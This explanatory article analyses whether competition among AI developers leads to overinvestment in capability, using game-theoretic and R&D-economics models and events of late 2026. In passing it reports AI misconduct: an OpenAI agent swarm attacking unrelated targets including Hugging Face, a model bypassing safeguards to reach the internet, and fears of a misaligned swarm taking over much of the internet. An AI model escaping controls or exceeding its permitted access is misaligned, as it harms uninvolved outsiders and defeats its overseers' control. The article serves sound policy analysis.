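# When competition in AI development leads to collective overinvestment in capability

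## Who is competing, and what overinvestment means

Collective overinvestment in AI capability happens when companies or states, each acting sensibly in its own interest, together build more capable AI, or build it faster, than would be best by some stated benchmark. The idea is older than AI. Economists know it from research contests and fisheries, and scholars of war know it from arms races. It became a practical question for AI in September 2026, when the head of one leading company asked the whole industry, including his own firm, to slow down. His rivals publicly agreed, but development continued.

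### The competitors and the resource they divide

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability reached. There are perhaps a dozen. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi in China. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart in capability and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

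The American and Chinese governments also compete. NDTV reports that President Trump has told AI leaders that American companies must not slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins", and his main worry is China. A company like OpenAI therefore has rivals at home and abroad, and a rule that ended the competition among American companies would not change the one with China.

All of them need compute, the specialised chips, data centres and power that train AI models and run them for customers. Anthropic's accounts give the best view of how one developer divides it, because the company filed a prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same months in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).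 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of that served paying customers and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, with the rest going to free access for the public.

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can use the same chips to serve customers, train the next model or test whether the current one deceives users. The company reports more customer demand than it has compute to meet. It therefore gives up sales today by using some of that compute for research.

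The figures combine capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, with safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. This is a large gap because much of the argument about racing is about the split between the two. The breakdown in Tom's Hardware has no separate line for safety.

### Why two sensible developers can both end up worse off

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decider, who therefore tends to ignore it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. AI produced one in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that the damage was minimal but fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet and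 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, nearly all of it to people who had no say in how fast the agents were trained. The hazard externality is the part of the catastrophe risk that a developer's speed creates and others bear.

An invented example shows how the externality and the rivalry work together. Two developers, A and B, serve a market that will yield a profit of 10 (say, in billions of dollars). Each can race (develop at full speed) or pace (hold capability to a speed that safety work can match). If both choose the same speed, they earn 5 each. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each developer that races also creates some chance of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry, which adds an expected loss (the probability of the disaster times its cost) of 2 for A and 2 for B. If both race, each therefore has an expected loss of 4 from disaster. Each cell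 lists A's result first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by pacing and 8 − 2 = 6 by racing, so A races. If B races, A gets 2 − 2 = 0 by pacing and 5 − 4 = 1 by racing, so A still races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 5 if both paced.

Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Both therefore defect, which is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, though the outcome need not be good for anyone.

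Suppose A switches from pacing to racing while B keeps pacing. A takes 3 in profit from B and bears an expected loss of 2, for a net gain of 1. B loses the 3 and also bears an expected loss of 2. The 3 comes from the contest, the part of a developer's reward that depends on beating its rivals, and it cancels out between the two companies. Their combined loss, 4 for every developer that races, comes entirely from the hazard. This particular trap requires both, since A would have no reason to race without the contest, and racing would not reduce the companies' combined payoff if there were no hazard.

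If the expected loss per racing developer rises from 2 to 4, A gets 8 − 4 = 4 by racing alone, less than the 5 it gets by pacing. If B races, A gets −3 by racing and −2 by pacing. Pacing is now the better choice whatever B does, even without a law or an agreement. The switch comes at a loss of 3, which is exactly the profit that a lone racer can take from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a result in the same direction using a much richer model, in which two firms adjust their speed continuously. Other payoffs produce a Stag Hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. Whether AI development is a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a question of fact about the size of the prize and of the danger, and people who use the phrase simply to describe the industry have assumed the answer.

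Still, the description is appealing, and an opinion piece in the Financial Express makes the same case without algebra. It argues that if OpenAI spends an extra half-year testing its next model for safety and Anthropic or Google does not slow down, OpenAI risks falling behind. Every company may therefore prefer a cautious industry, but none wants to be cautious alone. The piece proposes a common limit that binds every developer at once. In the table, such a rule removes the two cells in which one side races and the other paces, leaving a choice between 5 each and 1 each.

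### Three complaints under one name

People who say the industry overinvests may mean that it spends too much money for the same prize, that capability arrives too early, or that developers do too little safety work for the capability they have. These problems often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose an AI system needs $10 billion of capability research and $2 billion of safety research, and the best year for it to arrive is 2030, because hospitals, courts and employers need until then to prepare. One developer could spend those amounts and deliver the system in that year. Each of the other rows in the table describes a case where one thing goes wrong.

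| | Capability research | Safety research | Ready in | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it should be | $10bn | $2bn | 2030 | Nothing |
| Duplicated spending | $20bn | $4bn | 2030 | Two developers build the same thing, and $12bn buys nothing new |
| Early arrival | $10bn | $2bn | 2028 | The system is sound, but the institutions around it are not ready |
| Thin safety | $10bn | $0.5bn | 2030 | The date and the capability budget are right, but nobody knows whether the system is safe |

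(The row on duplicated spending assumes that the second project brings neither a better product nor insurance against the failure of the first. In practice it may bring both.)

These problems need different remedies. A merger would end the duplication without improving safety, and a larger safety budget would fix thin safety without ending the duplication. A later start date helps with early arrival, but it helps with thin safety only if somebody uses the extra time for safety work. Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He supports slowing down now because he considers current models a rich source of evidence on what goes wrong.

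Formal models often contain only some of these problems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development has no direct cost, so wasteful duplication cannot arise. Safety advances at a constant speed that neither firm can influence, and danger begins once the most capable system is ahead of safety. Arriving earlier therefore means arriving with less safety, so arriving too early and having too little safety become the same problem. This simplification is fair if safety depends mostly on slow things such as basic science and legislation. It fits less well where a company can move people from capability work to safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this in the autumn of 2026, when dozens of its engineers left capability work for safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than a hundred other employees were to follow.

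The most prominent complaint in late 2026 was that AI safety was inadequate. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources for the view that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. These sources are close to the work, and the gap they describe would be just as worrying if the industry were spending half as much.

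### Too much for whom

"Too much" has no meaning until someone names a benchmark, and there are three obvious candidates.

One benchmark is what a single developer wants for itself. In the example, A's favourite outcome is to race while B paces, which gives A a payoff of 6. Given what B actually does, A can't do better than its Nash equilibrium payoff, so neither company overinvests by this benchmark. A developer can do so only by mistake. For example, Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice the company's revenue at its mid-2026 pace. If customers fail to appear, shareholders will call that overinvestment.

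Another benchmark is the developers' combined payoff, which is 10 if both pace, 6 if one races and 2 if both race. By this measure, the equilibrium involves far too much investment.

Society's benchmark also counts the effects on everyone else, which can make racing better or worse than pacing. Let *w* be the net effect on outsiders of one more developer racing, which is the benefit of earlier medicines and cheaper services minus the outsiders' share of a possible disaster. Measuring these effects relative to the case in which both developers pace, society's total is 10 if both pace, 6 + *w* if one races and 2 + 2*w* if both do. If *w* is −20, the total is highest when both pace, and racing lowers it far more than it lowers the developers' joint total. If *w* is +10, the totals are 10, 16 and 22, so society does best when both race, even though the two developers would prefer to agree on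 a slowdown. Pacing is better for society when *w* is below 4, and racing is better when it is above 4. When *w* is above 4, both developers racing is therefore too much investment by their joint benchmark but the right amount by society's.

Nobody knows *w* for AI, and much of the public disagreement is about whether it is positive or negative. Amodei gives reasons for both views, warning of catastrophe but also writing that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The models usually leave *w* out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster affects firms only by costing them their future profits. They note that firms that also considered social losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

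"Society" is ambiguous as well. For a government it usually means the nation, and a national benchmark treats a rival country's lead as a loss. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", and objects that Amodei never specifies what the lead would consist of, how long it would last or how it would turn into military power. If the benchmark counts people in all countries equally, much of the investment that looks prudent to Washington or Beijing may only offset the other's.

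### From the September call to December 2026

Amodei published his essay on September 12. He said he wrote it then because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He proposed three steps: developers would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing development does not mean halting it. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access, whatever other developers did.

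Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction, according to an Axios column that Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026). Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that Altman then went further in a longer statement. He accepted that pacing has real downsides, said that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin, and said that they most need governments for international coordination. A voluntary accord at the White House and an open letter followed the same month.

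Developers kept releasing models in September. NDTV counted 16 launched by ten Chinese companies and at least ten to twelve launched or updated by the large American developers. A DeepSeek engineer rejected pacing outright, saying that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. The release counts are weak evidence about the effect of Amodei's essay, since they mix new models with minor variants, and developers had probably trained most of the September models before he published it. Later reports are stronger evidence. The Washington Post found that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were still releasing advanced models despite the calls to slow down, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. In early November, ABC News'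 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before.

Anthropic's prospectus also reflects developer A's reasoning. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that, except on outside evaluators, the company would pace itself only if the whole industry did, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it got AI to improve AI.

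Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model, the long and costly first stage of development, from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. OpenAI had already held back training of its most powerful models in September, after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet.

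In the table above, neither company would ever do this. OpenAI's pause is easier to explain, because an escape raises a developer's estimate of its own expected loss, and pacing is the better choice once that estimate exceeds 3. Amodei insists that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. But six weeks is short compared with a lead of a few months, and smaller research projects continued, so the company may have risked little of the prize. It is also possible that its leaders care about more than the prize, and the episode doesn't show which explanation is right.

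Both companies now want common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that a leading company also accelerates the field, and he outlines federal legislation. His proposals include a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and it argues that shared standards would keep caution from being a competitive disadvantage.

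Developers stuck in the lower right cell of the table would ask for such a rule, but so would two incumbents who wanted to keep newcomers out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because, he argues, large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. Safety advocates answer that small models carry dangers too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Developers gain from the rule either way, so their asking for it doesn't reveal their motive. Whether the rule is a good one depends on *w*, its effect on everybody else.

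According to the Axios column, there were no new laws and no real enforcement by the start of December, eleven weeks after the first essay. Even an American law would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. In Bauschard's account of the September essay, Amodei accepts that the democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

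## Why competing firms may also invest too little

Economists who study research spending have mostly worried that there is too little of it. A company that invents something useful can rarely charge each customer its full value, and it can't stop other companies from learning how it works. Companies therefore turn down some projects that would be worth more to society than they cost. AI developers face the same problem, which counteracts the pressure to overinvest from the Prisoner's Dilemma described above.

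### How much of the value innovators keep

The best-known estimate of the innovator's share comes from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Nordhaus treated the cost savings from productivity growth as the total gain, then used profit data to estimate how much of it producers kept. He estimated that American businesses kept about 2 percent between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to buyers through lower prices.

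That figure is an average over every kind of improvement, including many that no company could have kept to itself. A developer with few close rivals may keep a much larger share of the gains. The figure also measures how past gains were split, not how much another dollar of research would add.

In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1997) examined the social return on an extra dollar of research. Suppose a country moves one dollar from consumption to research this year, then cuts research next year by just enough to return its stock of knowledge to its original path. The social rate of return is the extra consumption this allows next year. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing productivity growth across industries that do more or less research, and Jones and Williams showed that this method, if anything, gives too low a figure. They took a return of 30 percent,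 from the cautious end of the published estimates, and compared it with the 7 percent a year that the stock market had earned over a century. In their model, the return falls in proportion as research grows, so research would have to be about four times larger to bring the return down to 7 percent. In the published version, Jones and Williams (1998) put the best level of research at two to four times the actual level, or more.

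This method gives only a total, so *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) models an economy with four separate distortions and calculates the amount of research that firms would do if they took each one into account. The table gives the results for an interest rate of 7 percent.

| What firms ignore | Change in research if they counted it |
|---|---|
| Customers gain more than they pay | +140% |
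| Later researchers build on the work | +16% to +36% |
| A new product takes profits from an old one | −24% |
| Rival teams duplicate each other's work | 0% to −75% |

The range in the last row reflects different assumptions about duplication. The model's firms spend 6.6 percent of output on research. The best share is 17 percent with no duplication and 6.5 percent with very heavy duplication, in which case the firms spend slightly too much. Jones and Williams found clear overinvestment only when duplication was extreme and interest rates were also very high, since high rates shrink the value of benefits that arrive decades later. They doubted that real duplication was that extreme, because they read the evidence as showing that 10 percent more research yields at least about 5 percent more new ideas.

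A dozen developers building similar AI systems may be closer to the extreme than the average industry. More importantly, the economic model doesn't include disasters, so it is useful for studying duplicated spending but hardly useful for studying inadequate safety precautions.

### Spillovers against business stealing

A knowledge spillover is what other firms learn from a company's research without paying for it. Business stealing is the profit an innovator takes from its rivals, and it accounts for much of the competition in AI. The two are hard to tell apart in data because a company may learn from a rival's discovery and lose customers to that rival at the same time.

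Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the effects of spillovers and rivalry by measuring how much American firms overlapped in the fields where they patented and the industries where they sold. Research by other firms patenting in the same fields should help a firm, while research by competitors for the same customers should hurt it. To estimate cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that the spillover effect was much larger than the rivalry effect, and that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

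Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and nearly tripled the number of firms, to 1,985. They estimated the social return to R&D at 58 percent and the private return at 14 percent. They also noted that if business stealing had outweighed spillovers, firms might have been in an "arms race" with too much research.

*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives formulas for breaking those percentages into their parts. Each additional dollar of research stock brings about 3.5 cents a year in output that the firm creates itself, 10 cents that it takes from rivals, and 54 cents in output at other firms that learn from it. The firm therefore gains roughly 14 cents (3.5 + 10), while the gain to society is about 58 cents (3.5 + 54), which excludes the 10 cents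 because rivals lose what the firm takes from them.

This result is useful for thinking about AI because it shows that fierce competition isn't enough to produce overinvestment. About three quarters of the private return to research comes from taking business from rivals, yet there is still far too little research.

The estimate relies on simple assumptions, including that all firms are the same size and have the same links to one another. The sample includes only listed companies with patents. Less knowledge may spill over from AI developers than from these firms, because AI developers keep some of their research private. The same data also contain a hint of racing. When a firm's competitors raised their research by 10 percent, its own research rose by about 5 percent relative to sales, and this link has strengthened since the mid-1990s.

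Broader reviews also suggest that firms invest too little in research. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) cites estimates of £5 to £20 in social value for each £1 of research, and Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers conclude that the benefits of innovation are many times its cost, even under conservative assumptions. These figures are averages across many kinds of research, most of which could never cause a catastrophe.

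### What tips the balance

If a developer is indifferent between pursuing a project and leaving it, the project's value to society depends entirely on its effects on everyone else. Rivals lose profit to the developer (business stealing), and outsiders bear some added risk. But other firms learn from the work (spillovers), and customers gain more than they pay. Firms overinvest when the losses to rivals and the risk to outsiders exceed the gains to other firms and customers.

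The numbers below are invented. The project costs $1 billion and brings the developer exactly $1 billion. In the starting case it also adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would cost outsiders $20 trillion, an expected loss of $0.2 billion.

| $ billion | Starting case | More danger | Fiercer contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business stealing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Uncounted risk | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
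| Spillovers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Customers' gains | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Net effect on others | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

In the starting case, the developer does too little research because it turns down projects that would benefit society. It does too much if the chance of disaster from a project rises above 1 in 40,000, but nobody can measure the danger of a single AI project that precisely. Business stealing can also lead to too much research without any extra danger, but only if it accounts for more than 90 percent of the developer's revenue from the project.

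Customers' gains from one developer's project are easy to exaggerate. If a rival would have offered nearly the same model three months later, the project gives customers three extra months of use and perhaps a lower price. The technology's full value counts as a gain from the project only if nobody else would have built it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with the speed that developers would choose jointly. In his illustrative scenario, three racing developers get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, while under a common rule they would take 69. The comparison leaves out customers' gains, which would favour a faster pace, and losses outside the industry, which would favour a slower one, so 69 months is not an estimate of what is best for society.

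### The case that the present pace is about right

Some critics accept that AI companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma but doubt that it matters much. They agree that companies take more risk because a small lead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy. However, they give two reasons for thinking that society would not choose a much slower pace than the present one.

Firms may also invest too little because governments slow AI down through export controls, tariffs and regulation. The politicians who impose these measures get the credit at home, while people all over the world get medicines later and pay more for services. This externality pushes against racing, but nothing makes the resulting underinvestment the same size as the overinvestment from racing. Export controls also slow some developers without ending the contest among the others, and, as Gan observes, the White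 House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed.

The other reason is that the people who drive AI development receive a large share of its benefits and bear a large share of its risks. Whether they go too fast depends on how closely the two shares match. Leaving research costs aside, a developer that received 2 percent of the benefits and bore 2 percent of the harm would make the same choices as society, but it would go too fast if it bore only a tenth of a percent of the harm. The shares may be fairly close for extinction, since a chief executive would die along with everyone else, although he also stands to gain wealth and fame that others don't. They are much further apart for a disaster that costs outsiders hundreds of billions of dollars, because a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth.

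The critics also argued that if developers truly wanted everyone to slow down, they would lobby for common limits while racing in the meantime, and the critics knew of no such lobbying. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have been doing something close to this. Their behavior is evidence against the critics' argument, but only weak evidence, since established companies may want rules for other reasons and the developers' joint interest is not the same as society's.

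### What a year of delay costs

So far, customers' gains have been counted as a sum of money. In the long run they also include economic growth and possibly much longer lives, both of which slower AI development would delay. Three recent works reach very different conclusions about how much risk these gains justify, mostly because their assumptions differ.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using AI for growth at any time, which ends the danger and keeps the gains. It should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises from its starting level of 6 to 10, the ratio of growth to risk.

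For the same technology and danger, when society should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the value of a year of life after *T* years is 6 + 0.1*T*. It reaches 10 after 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times higher and the chance of extinction has reached 33 percent. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a standard alternative, in which wellbeing approaches a ceiling), society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens lives, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer the way an extra car does.

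In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also from 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that may turn out to be harmful and is hard to abandon once in use. Society learns about the danger over time, so waiting has value. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, and that faster growth can justify slower adoption if the possible damage grows with the technology's power.

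An invented example shows why. Adopting a technology now brings a benefit of 5 this year. There is a 10 percent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case early adopters suffer damage next year equal to eight times next year's normal benefit. Waiting a year reveals whether it is harmful. If next year's benefit is also 5, waiting gives up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1 × 40 = 4, so society should adopt now. If the technology improves quickly and next year's benefit is 10, waiting still gives up 5 but avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 80 = 8, so society should wait. The result holds only if the damage is irreversible and the year of waiting is informative. If people learned about the dangers mainly by using the technology, waiting would be much less useful.

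Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the highest estimate of the harm from delay. Bostrom considers people alive today, who will otherwise die of age or disease. If they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, then launching it raises their expected years of life unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This calculation compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, Bostrom often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

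That 97 percent comes from assuming an enormous gain in lifespan and counting only people now alive. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted future generations as well and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Even if future generations are left out of the count, the case for speed depends on how much a delay reduces the risk. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. By Bostrom's reckoning, a year's delay is roughly worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than that proportion. In Gan's scenario, a delay of 51 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. Some 3 percent of people would die while waiting, but the chance of success would rise from 25 to 96 percent, so Bostrom's standard would favour the delay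 by a wide margin. Gan's figures are a scenario's assumptions and results, not forecasts, and if a delay reduced the risk by little enough, the same calculation would favour speed.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital expenditure of about $91 billion for 2025, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. In February 2026 it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year. Meta reported about $72 billion for 2025 and began 2026 planning to spend $115 billion to $135 billion.

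Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the company's AI spending in July 2024 by telling investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in being too slow.

Both men were talking about risks to their own companies. If Google falls behind because it built too little, much of what it loses goes to whichever company overtakes it. Underinvestment can therefore be the greater danger for each company even while the industry as a whole builds too much. But the statements would fit an industry that builds too little equally well, since a company that fears missing a valuable technology would say the same.

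Aaronson (2024), in *AI could become the 'new steel' as overcapacity risk goes unnoticed*, makes a similar point about governments. Each country had good reasons to want its own steel industry, and together they built far more capacity than the world needed. She counted more than 60 countries spending public money on AI and feared the same outcome. Besides waste, she worried that companies needing huge sums of capital may drop safeguards to attract it, and that money spent on AI can't go to other technologies.

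Steel had too few buyers, however, while Anthropic still reported more demand in 2026 than it had compute to meet. We also can't tell from a high total how developers divide the compute among customers, capability research and safety research. If the usual estimates of spillovers applied to AI, even these budgets could be too small.

A crash wouldn't settle whether firms had invested too much or too little. If demand fell short, shareholders would lose heavily, but customers would get cheap computing from the data centres left behind, at least until the chips wore out or became obsolete. Passengers have often gained in the same way from railways that lost money for their investors.

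## How a prize for arriving first combines with a shared risk

Competition can waste money even if the technology is perfectly safe. If the technology is dangerous, the waste is worse because rivals can sacrifice safety as well as money. The size of each effect is easier to see if we first consider the contest without the risk.

### A contest without danger

Suppose *N* developers compete for one prize of fixed size, and each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in a raffle. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

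A developer that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). One more dollar raises that probability by *y*/(*x* + *y*)². The developer keeps spending until an extra dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected prize. For a prize *P*, it therefore stops when

*P* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1.

If the developers are alike, they spend the same amount, so *y* = (*N* − 1)*x* and the total is *Nx*. Substituting these gives *x* = *P*(*N* − 1)/*N*², so together they spend (*N* − 1)/*N* of the prize.

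With a prize of $100 billion, two rivals spend $25 billion each, or half the prize in total, while five rivals spend $16 billion each, or 80 percent in total. Each of the five has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth $20 billion, so its expected profit is $4 billion. If all five cut their spending by nine tenths, their chances would stay the same and each one's expected profit would rise to $18.4 billion, but any one of them could then gain by spending more.

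The formula assumes that money buys nothing except a better chance of winning, and that a small lead in spending brings only a small advantage. If a small lead brings a larger advantage, total spending is higher and can reach the full value of the prize.

Research also brings the discovery forward. Models of patent races, which began with Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and a 1980 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, include this effect. If each firm has a steady 10 percent rate of success per year, one firm working alone takes ten years on average, while the first of five takes two. A firm's chance of finishing first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates, as in the raffle. Loury showed that firms can still invest too much, because each ignores that its success makes its rivals' work worthless.

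### Giving up safety to win

Models of patent races don't include disasters. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model that does. Each of *n* teams has some skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

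A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount *ε* while the others stay at *s*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 rather than 1 − *e*. The gain is *εse*/*μ*.
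- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now bears *ε* more risk. The loss is *ε*/*n*.

The two are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. These are the same fractions as in the raffle, with safety in place of money. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

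Knowing more about skill makes disaster more likely in this model. When two teams have full enmity and *μ* = 2, they take complete precautions if they know nothing about their skills. If each knows its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If each also knows the other's skill, the chance is 42 percent, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the danger too. But when each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams lower the danger by making a weak and reckless team less likely to win.

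Full enmity is a strong assumption for two American companies, whose owners would survive coming second. It may be more realistic for governments that regard a rival's lead as a grave danger. The model also assumes that all the danger comes from the winner's AI at the end of the race. The attack on Hugging Face happened during development, so a developer can do damage without winning.

### Racing at an expected loss

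Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present a newer model, in which companies must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assumes that being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people, is worth a great deal. It also assumes that an unsafe AGI could be catastrophic. Spending more on safety lowers that risk but slows a company down, which reduces its chance of being first.

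They find that dividing the same total resources among more firms moves some of those resources from safety to speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. They also find a critical number of firms above which each firm expects to lose from AGI rather than gain, but all of them race anyway.

An invented example shows how the second result, which sounds irrational, can arise. Five companies with equal chances of winning race for a prize of 10, so each can expect 2 if there is no disaster. The race has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster, in which case each company would lose 10. Each company therefore expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, and all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one withdrew, the other four would continue, with perhaps a 28 percent chance of disaster. The company that withdrew would expect −2.8, which is worse than −1.6, so it stays.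 With only two companies and a 20 percent chance of disaster, each would expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, and racing would be profitable.

Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an account from the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. The argument depends on the disaster hurting a company that has left the race about as much as one that stayed. That is true of extinction but less clear for a disaster that mostly destroys the value of AI companies, because owners who had already sold would escape part of the loss. In the example, if leaving cut a company's loss from 10 to 5, its expected payoff would be −1.4 if it left and −1.6 if it stayed, so it would leave.

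Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In this analysis, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough for safety work as well as capability. A firm that expects to gain from AGI also has more reason to protect that gain. Limits on computing power, a common proposal, could therefore raise that risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda prefers limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety before speed could also help, partly by making private rivals more cautious.

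The same reasoning fits companies that spend billions on the race while asking for rules. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported such a request three days before Amodei's first essay. According to UChicago Harris, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks firms may want common constraints to reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Competition can speed up or delay AI releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release AI whose safety is uncertain. A large first-mover advantage can cause firms to release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait for a rival to release first, so that it can learn from what goes wrong without taking the risk itself. If every firm hopes to do this, too few enter. The frequent releases of 2026 suggest that waiting isn't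 the main problem among frontier developers, though it may explain some caution among the banks and hospitals that could use their models.

### The price of a month's delay

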